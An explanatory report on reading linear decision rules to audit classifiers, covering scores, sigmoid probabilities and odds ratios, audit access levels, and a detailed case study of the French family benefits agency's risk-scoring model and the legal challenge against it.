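# Reading linear decision rules to audit learned classifiers

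## The parts of a linear decision rule

A linear decision rule sorts cases into two groups by giving each case a score. Each case is described by a list of numbers called features, such as a borrower's income or the number of times a word occurs in an email. The rule multiplies each feature by a fixed number called its weight, adds the products and a constant to get the score, and compares the score with a cut-off. Any program that sorts cases into groups is a classifier, and it is a learned classifier if an algorithm chose its weights from examples with known answers. Learning methods such as logistic regression, the perceptron and the basic support vector machine choose the weights differently, but all produce a rule of this form.

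Linear decision rules are common where someone may have to explain a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' features include the average age of a person's accounts and the number of late payments. Some public agencies score people similarly, and most neural network classifiers also use a linear rule as their last step.

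### Score, threshold and boundary

Write the features of one case as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the weights as w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and the constant as b. The score is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

or z = w·x + b for short, where the dot stands for "multiply matching entries and add". The threshold is the value of the score at which the decision changes.

Suppose a lender looks at two features: x₁, the money an applicant has left each month after rent, in hundreds of euros, and x₂, the number of late payments in the past two years. The weights are 0.5 and −1, the constant is −1, and the lender grants the loan when the score is 0 or more. An applicant with 600 euros left over and three late payments scores 0.5 × 6 − 1 × 3 − 1 = −1, so the lender refuses. Either one fewer late payment or another 200 euros left over each month would have raised the score to 0, and the lender would have granted the loan.

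The constant can be absorbed into the threshold. If the lender drops the −1 from the score and raises the threshold from 0 to 1, every applicant gets the same answer. Applicants who score exactly at the threshold lie on the decision boundary. With two features the boundary is a straight line (here x₂ = 0.5x₁ − 1), with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane.

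Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a rule with six features that judges whether a film review is favourable. The review has three positive words (weight 2.5 each), two negative words (−5 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- or second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark. The sixth feature is the logarithm of the review's length, 4.19, with a weight of 0.7, and the constant is 0.1. The score is 0.833, so the verdict is favourable. Writing out each product shows that the review's length decides the verdict, since length contributes 2.93 points and everything else totals −2.1. With the same word counts, a review of fewer than about twenty words would have been judged unfavourable.

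The classification of a score exactly at the threshold is a matter of convention. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, count a score of 0 as a yes, like the lender above, whereas Jurafsky and Martin count it as a no. Hardly anyone scores exactly at the threshold if the features are continuous, but some people do if the features are small whole numbers, and the convention then determines their outcomes.

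### From score to probability

A score can be any number, positive or negative. Logistic regression turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

an S-shaped curve that climbs from near 0 for very negative scores to near 1 for very positive ones and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. A probability threshold of 0.5 is therefore the same thing as a score threshold of 0. If the lender's weights came from a logistic regression on past loans, the refused applicant's score of −1 stands for an estimated 27% chance of repayment.

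The weights become easier to interpret in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Putting the sigmoid in for p and simplifying gives p/(1 − p) = eᶻ: the score is the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding an amount w to the score turns eᶻ into eᶻ⁺ʷ, which equals eᶻ × eʷ. So whatever adds to the score multiplies the odds. The factor eʷ by which one more unit of a feature multiplies the odds, with the other features fixed, is that feature's odds ratio. For the applicant with 600 euros to spare, each late payment fewer multiplies the odds of repayment by e, about 2.72:

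| Late payments | Score | Odds of repayment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

The factor is the same in every row, while the gain in probability shrinks from 23 points to 15 as the curve flattens. For quick reading, a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, as Molnar, in *Logistic Regression*, points out. Molnar also advises checking whether the probabilities are calibrated, that is, whether cases rated at 60% really turn out positive 60% of the time. The formula does not guarantee it. (Usage is loose in this area. Jurafsky and Martin apply the term "odds ratio" to p/(1 − p) itself, which is just the odds.)

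UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* uses data on 200 students, in which 17 of the 91 males and 32 of the 109 females were in an honours class. The odds of being in the class are 17 to 74 for males and 32 to 77 for females. Dividing the female odds by the male odds gives an odds ratio of 1.81. A logistic regression with sex as its only feature gives being female a weight of 0.593, and e to the power 0.593 is also 1.81. When maths and reading scores are added to the rule, the odds ratio for being female rises to 2.66, because the comparison is now between students with equal scores.

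A rule can also contain a feature that is the product of two others, and the weights on all three must then be interpreted together. UCLA fits a rule with sex, maths score and their product, in which the weight on being female is −2.9 and the weight on the product is 0.067. Despite the large negative weight on being female, the rule assigns female students higher odds than male students with the same maths score when that score is above about 43, which is below the average of about 50.

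### What the weights look like in space

The list of weights w has one entry per feature, so one can draw it as an arrow in the same space as the applicants. The lender's arrow is (0.5, −1), which points towards more money and fewer late payments and is perpendicular to the decision boundary. For example, an applicant with 200 euros and no late payments and another with 400 euros and one late payment both score 0, so both are on the boundary. The step from the first to the second is (2, 1), and it changes the score by 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Two arrows are perpendicular when the products of their matching entries add up to zero, as they do here and for every other step along the boundary, since the score stays at 0.

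The shortest path across the boundary therefore runs along w. For the refused applicant at (6, 3), it leads to (6.4, 2.2), which means 40 euros more and 0.8 fewer late payments. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that would have received the other decision, and this is the nearest one. It is not much use as advice, since late payments come in whole numbers. Which counterfactual is nearest also depends on the units, which here happen to treat 100 euros and one late payment as equal distances.

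Doubling the weights to 1 and −2 and the constant to −2 doubles every score but changes no signs, so every applicant gets the same decision. Any other positive multiplier also preserves the decisions, provided a threshold other than 0 is multiplied by the same factor. The decisions depend only on the proportions between the numbers, and in both versions one late payment cancels 200 euros a month. Ng and Ma argue from this that the raw size of a score is a poor measure of confidence, since anyone can inflate it without changing any decisions. The probabilities do change, though. The refused applicant's doubled score of −2 would mean a 12% chance of repayment instead of 27%, so a lender who requires a probability of, say, 0.8 would have to adjust that requirement after rescaling the weights to keep the same decisions.

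### What an auditor wants to know

In this report, an audit is an examination of a classifier by someone other than its user, to find out what its decisions are based on and whom they affect. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the word more broadly, to include checks by an organisation's own staff. They divide outside auditors into firms that the organisation hires and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits.

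Some of an auditor's questions are easy to answer when the rule is linear, such as whether a feature matters at all. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a feature as sensitive if two inputs that differ only in that feature receive different decisions. For a linear rule whose features can take any value, such a pair exists exactly when the feature's weight is not zero. If the rule has no product terms, the sign of the weight shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the score. It is harder to tell whose decisions a feature can change, because that also depends on their other features. A yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.6 can change the decision only for people whose other features put them within 0.6 of the threshold, and there may be thousands of such people or none.

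A forbidden feature can still affect a decision through other features. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of occupation, which is highly gendered in many societies. Deleting sex from the inputs does not remove its influence if occupation remains. Several features that each predict sex only slightly may also predict it accurately together. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports that fairness research has generally found that omitting a sensitive feature is not enough to prevent discrimination.

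In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) give a way to measure whether part of a weighted sum acts as a proxy for a protected attribute, for models whose output is the score itself. A part may include all of a term, a fraction of it, or none of it. For each part, they calculate its squared correlation with the protected attribute and its variance as a share of the whole score's variance. A part is a proxy if both values reach chosen thresholds. The fractions matter. In one of the paper's illustrations, the first term correlates too weakly with the attribute to be a proxy and the second accounts for too little of the score's variance, but seven tenths of the first plus all of the second meets both thresholds. Proxies can't be identified from the weights alone, because the correlations and variances depend on the people being scored.

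### Three levels of access

At a minimum, an auditor has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns scores, n + 1 queries are enough to recover a linear rule with n features. An input of all zeros returns b, and setting one feature at a time to 1 returns b plus that feature's weight. If the system returns only yes or no, the number of queries grows roughly as n·log(1/ε), where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. Yadav and colleagues show that a single query is enough to test a feature for sensitivity if the owner also returns the nearest counterfactual. In the lender example, the step from (6, 3) to its counterfactual (6.4, 2.2) is (0.4, −0.8), which is the weight vector times 0.8. A feature with zero weight would not change. Their proof assumes that the owner answers truthfully.

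Researchers disagree about how far to trust a model's answers to an auditor's queries. Cen and Alur want query access as the minimum for any audit, because the same training data or procedure can yield many different models and only the finished one can be judged on its behaviour. They consider the answers guaranteed to match what the system does in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that developers who know the test can adjust the outputs on it, and that an auditor's choice of queries biases the result. Their main concern is large neural networks, which have far too many possible inputs to cover. The objection about query choice is much weaker for a linear rule, because a few well-chosen queries determine the whole rule, but developers could still adjust the outputs on a test they know.

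At the next level of access, the auditor has the published rule (its weights, constant and threshold). Anyone can then compute the decision for any person, real or hypothetical. Queries are still useful for checking that the deployed system follows the published rule.

At the third level, the auditor has both the rule and data on the people it scores, and needs both to count those near the threshold or look for proxies. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, auditors must report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from historical records, and may not infer missing demographic details. An auditor with the exact weights but no records could not calculate those rates.

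### When the features are learned

All of this works only if a person can understand the features. Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He argues that no one can hold a rule with too many features in mind, and that weights on heavily engineered or anonymous features have no intuitive meaning.

A deep neural network computes its own features from inputs such as pixels, using a stack of layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A common one keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. The results, called activations, are the next layer's input. Without the nonlinear step, the whole stack would reduce to a single linear function, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. Training sets the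 weights of all layers together, so the activations are learned features, and nobody decides in advance what they measure. The last layer is usually a linear rule on these features, so lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe neural networks as linear models in which at least some of the feature transformations are learned too. Poole and Mackworth, in *Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a small example with three inputs x, y and z, each 0 or 1, where the right answer is y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. No linear rule on the three inputs gets every case right, but a linear rule with the score 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5 does, where h₁ and h₂ are hand-made features. The first, h₁ = max(0, x + y − 1), is 1 only when x and y are both 1, and the second, h₂ = max(0, z − x), is 1 only when z is 1 and x is 0. When they trained a network of the same shape on examples, it came within 1% of the right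 outputs with a final score of −4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95. Its learned h₁ and h₂ were untidy mixtures of the inputs, and Poole and Mackworth acknowledge that even in a case this simple it is difficult to explain why the network works.

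## What published weights and thresholds show: the French benefit score

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has used logistic regression since 2010 to select households for checks by its staff. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, largely based on what recipients declare about themselves. The rule's features are things anyone can name, unlike the learned features of a neural network. They include income, the ages of the children and the benefits a household receives. Every month the rule gives each household a risk score between 0 and 1. According to Amnesty International (2024) and 14 other organisations, which challenged the rule in court, a score closer to 1 means a higher estimated probability that the agency has overpaid the household.

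A high score can lead to a request for documents or to a far more intrusive inspection. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, an account of a joint investigation with Le Monde, describes inspectors who may arrive unannounced, count toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home, question neighbours and go through bank records.

### How the rule became public

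CNAF at first refused to release its code. It argued that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to fit them, according to a reply quoted by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. In December 2022, the commission that advises on access to official documents concluded that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to hand over older ones, as a lawyer for the group recalls in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. La Quadrature du Net and Le Monde then obtained and analysed the 2010 and 2014 models, although the agency masked a few variable names in the copies it sent the group.

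In January 2026, CNAF published the source code of a new model online as the model came into use. The previous model dates from 2018 and ran in local offices from the end of 2019. A table on CNAF's website, *Modèle DMDE 2018*, lists that model's variables and odds ratios.

### Adding up 33 weights

Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde focused on the model in use from 2014 to 2020. It has 33 variables, which together can take more than 100 values, and each value has its own weight between −0.81 and +0.89. Each value acts as a yes-or-no feature. For example, a household either has children or does not, and the rule adds the matching weight. The possible totals, which Lighthouse Reports calls raw scores, run from −12.89 to 9.83. The sigmoid function turns them into risk scores.

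A weight of 0.89 multiplies the odds by 2.4 and a weight of −0.81 divides them by 2.2, so no single value decides a case, and a household gets near either end of the range only if a great many of its values move the score in the same direction. An auditor can still learn a good deal from the signs of the weights. Low disposable income, benefits for low-income households, youth and disability benefits all raise the score, and so do divorce and having children, especially children over 18. A high income lowers it sharply. More than half of the variables describe a household's demographics or finances, and most of the rest record its dealings with the agency.

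The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret, because only the differences between weights for the same variable matter. If CNAF added 0.5 to every weight for marital status and subtracted 0.5 from the constant, no household's score would change.

Because the sigmoid curve is steepest at 0, adding 0.89 to a raw score of 0 raises the risk score from 0.50 to 0.71, whereas adding it to a raw score of −4 raises it only from 0.02 to 0.04. La Quadrature du Net uses this to argue that life events affect households unequally. Moving house or separating adds to anyone's score, but a well-off household starts so low that the event will not trigger a check, while a household on minimum income already scores so high that even the slightest such event may trigger one.

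### Simulated households

Lighthouse Reports had the rule but no records of the people it scored, so the reporters built profiles. For each profile they fixed the values that define it. A "struggling parent", for example, has children and an income of 577 to 942 euros per household member. They then varied all the other variables to find the lowest and highest raw scores such a household could get, a and b, and averaged the sigmoid between those two bounds. Written out, the average is

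(ln(1 + eᵇ) − ln(1 + eᵃ)) / (b − a).

By this method, a family with a stable income has an average risk score of 0.33, and a person who works and receives disability benefit has an average of 0.66. CNAF has no national cut-off, since regional offices carry out the checks, but its statistics show that 89% of the beneficiaries flagged by the model had a risk score of 0.6 or more. The reporters therefore used 0.6 as an approximate cut-off. The average disabled worker is above it, while a family with a stable income would reach it only if nearly every other variable raised its score.

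The averaging treats every raw score between a and b as equally likely, but real households are not spread evenly. Reaching either extreme requires dozens of variables to take their worst or best values together, and some combinations are rare. For example, Lighthouse Reports notes that having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score but tends to go with being over 34, which lowers it. Applied to the model's whole range, the formula gives an average of 0.43. The true average was probably much lower. Only about 11% of households in the random sample behind the 2018 model had an overpayment of the kind CNAF was looking for, and a logistic regression with a constant predicts that same share on average across the sample. The profile figures are therefore useful for comparing types of household but are poor estimates of anyone's actual risk.

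La Quadrature du Net instead simulated five invented families, each with two children. It filled in all of the thirty or so variables with plausible values and changed only those related to work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. This avoids impossible combinations but requires many assumptions, and the group presents the results as indicative only. Like the journalists, it found that affluent families score far below families on minimum income and disabled workers. CNAF's own analysis of checks in 2015 gives both sets of results some support. It showed that single-parent families faced more than twice as many checks as their share of recipients would predict.

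### Jumps at a bin edge

Many of the variables in the 2014–2020 model are continuous quantities that CNAF cut into categories. One variable is the number of months since the household last emailed the agency. The score goes down if the last email was less than two months ago, up if it was three to four months ago, and down again at five months.

Lighthouse Reports describes a household with a risk score of 0.52, which would not normally face a check. Its raw score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08. The cut-off, a risk score of 0.6, corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the household is 0.33 short. Single weights reach 0.89, so a change of category can add that much. Three months without contacting the benefits agency could therefore lead to a check that one email could have prevented.

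Dividing the number of months into bins with separate weights lets the score rise and then fall as time passes, whereas a single weight would only let it rise or fall steadily. The pattern may be real, or it may be an accident of the sample from which CNAF estimated the weights. It is impossible to tell which from the weights alone, and Lighthouse Reports could not find out how the agency had chosen the bin edges.

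### An odds ratio is not a risk multiplier

The table for the 2018 model lists odds ratios instead of weights, which is the same information. A household whose file is in the name of someone from outside the EU has an odds ratio of 1.6, compared with 1 for French nationals and 1.1 for other EU nationals. In the sample, 18.9% of the non-EU group had a large, long-running overpayment, against 10.1% of the French group. Those raw rates correspond to an odds ratio of 2.1, so other variables in the model absorb part of the difference and the weight on nationality carries the rest. (In some rows of the table the odds ratio and the raw rate even point in opposite directions.)

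Suppose the person named on a household's file is French and the household has a risk score of 0.55. Its odds are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. If that person came from outside the EU and nothing else changed, the odds would be 1.6 times as high, or 1.96, which is a risk score of 0.66. With a cut-off of 0.6, nationality alone would decide the outcome for any household that would score between about 0.48 and 0.6 if that person were French.

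CNAF heads the column of odds ratios "multiplicateur de risque", or risk multiplier. A reading note under the table explains that, other things being equal, a couple without children is 1.6 times as likely to have a large overpayment as a couple with children. That would be a risk ratio, one probability divided by another, and an odds ratio is something else. If a household's risk is p and its odds are multiplied by r, its new risk is

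rp / (1 − p + rp).

The highest odds ratio in the table is 3.3, for households that had a legal dispute with the agency in the past year. The table below applies that ratio to different starting risks.

| Risk without a dispute | Risk × 3.3 | Actual risk with a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 33% | 27% |
| 30% | 99% | 59% |
| 50% | 165% | 77% |

The two readings nearly coincide for very small risks, which is probably why the confusion is so common. They differ substantially for high-risk households, which are the ones CNAF checks. CNAF has repeated the mistake since the 2018 model. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the detailed note on the new model, states that one variable raises the risk score by a factor of 2.9, but a household at 0.5 would go to 0.74.

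### What CNAF changed in 2026

Like the old model, the new one predicts overpayments that total at least 600 euros and last at least six months. CNAF fitted it to 12,000 randomly chosen files that its staff had checked, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. If CNAF had instead used files flagged by an earlier model, it would have had little information about the households that model did not flag.

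CNAF says it kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It dropped sex and address because no rule explains such a link for either. It also dropped nationality, which it considered especially sensitive, even though some rules differ for foreigners. It removed records of past checks and disputes, as well as data on recipients' behaviour, such as emails, phone calls and logins, so the email variable and the legal dispute variable, which had an odds ratio of 3.3, are gone. CNAF considered variables for disability benefits, but they failed the statistical selection. A disability benefit presumably still counts towards a household's total benefits, though, and that total has a weight in the score.

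There are really two models, because the way people declare their income has changed. Since March 2025, and slightly earlier in five local offices, recipients of two benefits have received quarterly forms with the income already filled in from employers' and other agencies' data. The benefits are the RSA, France's minimum income, and the prime d'activité, a top-up for people in low-paid work. One model, with 17 variables, covers months before the change, and another, with 11, covers months after it. A household's final score weights the two by the number of months each covers, until the first disappears in March 2027. The annex to the detailed note gives odds ratios for both, including these:

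| Household's situation | Before pre-filled forms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Both partners work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Court-appointed guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Total benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work top-up of 150 to 250 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
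| In-work top-up above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Minimum income above 560 euros a month | 1.8 | not used |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Repeatedly corrected pre-filled income downwards | not used | 2.9 |

The annex leaves out the constant, so readers can compare households but cannot calculate a household's score. In the newer model, a household with an income below 0.4 times the minimum wage, a top-up above 250 euros and total benefits between 200 and 1,400 euros has its odds multiplied by 2.6 × 1.8 = 4.7. The multiplier is 0.4 for a household that earns at least twice the minimum wage and gets less than 200 euros in benefits, none of it the top-up. If the two are otherwise alike, the first has nearly twelve times the odds of the second. If the second household's risk were 4%, the first's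 would be about 33%.

The bin edges are still there, but CNAF now explains many of them. It tested 18, 19 and 20 as the age limit for grown-up children, found all three significant and chose the one most closely correlated with overpayments. Other edges follow the official amounts of particular benefits. Scores still jump at these edges. In the older of the two models, a rise in a household's average top-up from 249 to 251 euros a month multiplies its odds by 2.7/1.9, or 1.42, which would lift a risk score of 0.52 to 0.61.

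The child support variable in the older model shows why an auditor should compare the weights of all of a variable's values and not rely on its name. CNAF gives the same odds ratio, 1.9, to households that declared receiving child support in their quarterly forms and to households that declared receiving none. Only households that never had to answer the question have an odds ratio of 1. The variable therefore separates people who fill in this part of the quarterly form from people who do not. La Quadrature du Net predicted something similar in 2023, when it argued that the agency could always swap a politically sensitive variable for an acceptable one. Its example was replacing direct references to minimum-income benefits with a count of events tied to quarterly declarations. The 2026 model, however, includes the benefits openly. Its older version also counts the RSA and the top-up, so the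 child support variable adds to their effect.

CNAF estimated the weight behind the odds ratio of 2.9 for downward corrections with the help of employers' pay data. Nobody in the sample could have corrected a pre-filled form, because the 12,000 files date from October 2021 to March 2023, before such forms existed. New checks will be needed to find out whether people who do correct their forms carry the same risk. They are a small minority, since CNAF reported in April 2026 that recipients accept 96% of the pre-filled declarations without asking for a change.

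### What the cut-off reveals

An auditor can sometimes work out from a threshold how its owner weighs two kinds of mistake. Suppose a needless check does harm F and a missed overpayment does harm M. For a household with probability p of an overpayment, checking has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of pM. The check is worthwhile if pM is at least (1 − p)F, which is the same as saying that the odds p/(1 − p) are at least F/M. At the threshold t the two harms are equal, so

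F/M = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to a needless check and a missed overpayment. A threshold of 0.6 is as if CNAF considered a needless check 1.5 times as harmful as a missed overpayment. At 0.9, the ratio would be 9.

This reading requires calibrated probabilities, and CNAF's do not appear to be calibrated. With calibrated scores, if 89% of flagged households have a risk score of at least 0.6, then at least 53% of flagged households should have a large, long-running overpayment. According to figures that CNAF gave Lighthouse Reports for more than 700,000 checks since 2019, only 35% had to repay anything. Missed overpayments may explain part of this gap, as may the age of the 2018 model's data, which ended in March 2017, before the government reformed both the in-work top-up and housing benefit. The model does find overpayments more often than random checks did in 2016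 and 2017, when the figure was about 15%.

A second obstacle would remain even with perfect calibration, because nobody at CNAF chose 0.6. Inspectors work through a list of households in descending order of score, so the effective cut-off depends on how many checks they have time for. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of the agency's ethics committee, records that staff check the top 1% of scores almost exhaustively and that the great majority of checks fall within the top 5%. CNAF carried out about 254,000 checks based on the score in 2021 and 166,000 in 2024. Fewer checks mean a higher effective cut-off, even if the agency's view of needless visits has not changed. CNAF now expects pre-filled forms to free up staff, which would lower the cut-off again. Anyone who inferred the agency's view of needless visits from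 the cut-off would mistake each of these staffing changes for a change of values.

According to the same minutes, 37% of households with a score of 0.9 or more went unchecked for at least twelve months. CNAF takes this as a sign that inspectors use their own judgement. Some of these households may have been excluded automatically, because the agency's rules required 12 or 18 months between two checks of this kind. Inspectors also plan their visits around travel. The figure is hard to reconcile with checks on nearly all of the top 1% unless those exclusions explain much of it.

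The number of checks also affects who is checked. Under the 2018 model, single parents made up 43% of the households in the top 5% of scores and 49% of those in the top 1%. If an office using the same weights works further down the list, single parents will therefore make up a somewhat smaller share of the households it checks.

### Why error rates by group need other data

The 2026 model has no variable for single parenthood. Its variable for the adults' employment has four categories, and 98% of single parents fall into "other situations", along with other single people and some one-earner couples. CNAF made this the reference category, so its odds ratio is 1, and the minutes conclude that it neither raises nor lowers risk. That does not follow, because the choice of reference is arbitrary. If CNAF had chosen two-earner couples, whose odds ratio is now 0.8, the category containing single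 parents would have an odds ratio of 1.25, and every household's score would be the same. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, the challengers' brief dated 30 January 2026, also overlooks the choice of reference when it argues that a protected criterion counts against people if its odds ratio is above 1. Such a ratio shows only that a category scores higher than the reference category.

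Neither of the two 2026 models has a variable for single parents, but other features, such as the benefits they receive, bring them to the top of the list. They make up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the older model and 40% in the newer one. According to the minutes, 31% of single parents have a large overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, and single parents account for 27% of large overpayments. These figures imply that single parents are only about 16% of recipient households.

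To tell whether a group that is checked more often is also checked by mistake more often, an auditor needs the false positive rate, the share of households with correct payments that the agency nevertheless checks. Suppose CNAF checks the 1% of the 13.8 million households with the highest scores, and 49% of those checked are single parents, as found under the 2018 model. It would then check about 68,000 of 2.2 million single-parent households, or 3.1%, and 0.6% of all others. Suppose also that 35% of checks in both groups find a real overpayment. Then 2.9% of single parents with correct payments would be checked, against about 0.5% of other households with correct payments. Although the checks would be equally accurate for both groups, a single parent with correct payments would be about six times as likely to be checked. The gap would shrink if checks on single parents found overpayments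 more often, but they would have to do so about 90% of the time to close it.

An auditor could not tell from the weights which of these situations is the real one, because the false positive rate also depends on how many people in each group have each combination of features and on what checks of those people would find. Lighthouse Reports had neither kind of data, so it could not compare error rates between groups. CNAF has both for its random sample, since it checked those files whatever their score, but the sample is small for this purpose. The top 1% of 12,000 files is 120 households, so a comparison at that cut-off would rest on a few dozen people per group, or fewer for a minority such as non-EU nationals. The agency's plans for monitoring the new model include counting how often it checks different groups and how often checks find an overpayment overall, but not measuring error rates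 by group.

Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that CNAF released the code in January but not the data from which it learned the weights, and likens this to a recipe without its ingredients. The comparison slightly understates the code's usefulness, since anyone can use it to compute the score of any household they describe and to find every bin edge. But nobody can compute the effects on groups from the code, so the comparison is fair on that point. There are good reasons not to publish the data, which contain the incomes and family circumstances of thousands of households. CNAF could publish more tables drawn from them. Its statisticians had already produced a study in October 2025 comparing the households in the top 5% of scores with all recipients, which the challengers obtained and gave to the court.

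### The case before the Conseil d'État

The challenge began in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The 15 organisations want the court to make CNAF abandon the score, and ten more joined them in January 2026. They rely on the statisticians' study to claim indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. According to their brief, the study shows that single mothers, low-income households and households with a non-EU member are all over-represented in the top 5%, under both the 2026 model and its predecessor. If so, removing nationality from the inputs did not eliminate the difference between nationalities. CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. The challengers reply that the study covers every recipient in 2024, and that the top 5% includes nearly everyone the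 agency checks because of their score. The minutes support the challengers at least on single parents, whose share is even larger in the top 1%.

The organisations also allege direct discrimination, arguing that variables such as income, benefits and children's ages are protected criteria or close to them. CNAF replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The organisations respond that CNAF is confusing two uses of the data, because counting a household as poor does no harm when calculating its benefits but does when selecting it for a check. They also argue that the score amounts to an automated decision under EU data protection law, citing a 2023 ruling on the German credit score SCHUFA.

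The agency argues more broadly that French law allows a difference in treatment if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. It says that it looks for errors, not fraud, and that a person decides on every check. It also considers economic circumstances unavoidable in the model, because the benefits most prone to error are those that depend on income. It adds that a random draw would mean more checks on households with no income, who have less to declare and so make fewer mistakes. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit, correctly stresses that the model accounts for less than 1% of all checks. However, 92% of the agency's checks are automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. The detailed note puts the model's share of on-site checks at 46%, which is more relevant to anyone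 worried about a visit.

Some of the criticism is out of date. ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a joint statement by the 25 organisations, lists disability benefits among the factors that raise the score, but CNAF had published a model with no variable for them five days earlier. But CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias in more than a decade of using them, as its director confirmed to Le Monde in 2023.

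The Défenseur des droits, France's independent public rights authority, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. The full opinion has not been published, but the technology site Génération-NT quotes parts of it. It says the tool appears to cause excessive checks on the poorest recipients, and that a presumption of indirect discrimination based on economic vulnerability "seems established". The joint statement describes this as confirmation of serious discrimination, which is stronger than the quoted wording. CNAF can still justify itself against a presumption, though its ethics committee accepts that the burden of proof is on CNAF.

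The written phase of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. They have asked the Conseil d'État to refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply in every member state. News searches up to early December 2026 found no report of a hearing or ruling.

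## Why a weight is not the importance of its feature

CNAF's published odds ratios are enough to compare any two households' scores. But ranking features by the size of their weights can give a badly wrong order of importance, even when every weight is correct. The sign of a weight can also mislead.

### Units

The lender's rule gave a weight of 0.5 to every hundred euros left after rent and −1 to every late payment. If the lender records the money in single euros, its weight becomes 0.005, and in thousands of euros it becomes 5. All three versions accept and refuse the same people. But if the size of a weight measured importance, a late payment would be 200 times as important as money in the version with single euros, and a fifth as important in the version with thousands.

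The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, a measure of how widely the feature varies between cases. If the standard deviation is 400 euros for spare money and 0.8 for late payments, the results are 2 and 0.8, whatever units the features are measured in. But the results depend on who applies. If a broker sends only people with similar incomes, the standard deviation of spare money might fall to 100 euros, and its result would drop to 0.5. Late payments would then rank above spare money, although the rule is the same.

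For a yes-or-no feature that applies to a share p of cases, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small for rare features. In the 2018 model, a recent legal dispute has an odds ratio of 3.3 and the highest bracket of earned income 0.3. The weights are the logarithms of these ratios, 1.19 and −1.20, so they are almost equal in size. But the dispute applies to 0.8% of files and the income bracket to 13%. Multiplied by the standard deviations, the weights are about 0.11 and −0.40. A dispute therefore greatly changes the scores of the few households that have one, but has very little effect on how the other households rank.

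### Features that move together

Suppose a lender records both monthly income and yearly income divided by twelve, and the two always agree. An applicant's score is then the same under the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). It is also the same under (3, −1), which gives the second feature a negative weight even though applicants with a higher value of that feature always score higher. We cannot tell which weights are right from data in which the two features agree, however much of it we have.

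The choice depends on the training method instead. Many methods add a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the method splits the weight evenly. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, it is 2 for both. When features are nearly identical, the method with this second penalty, the lasso, tends to keep one and drop the rest. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that biologists looking for genes behind a disease often prefer the elastic net for this reason, since it combines both penalties and spreads the weight over correlated genes. A gene with zero weight in a lasso may be as closely related to the disease as the gene that the lasso kept.

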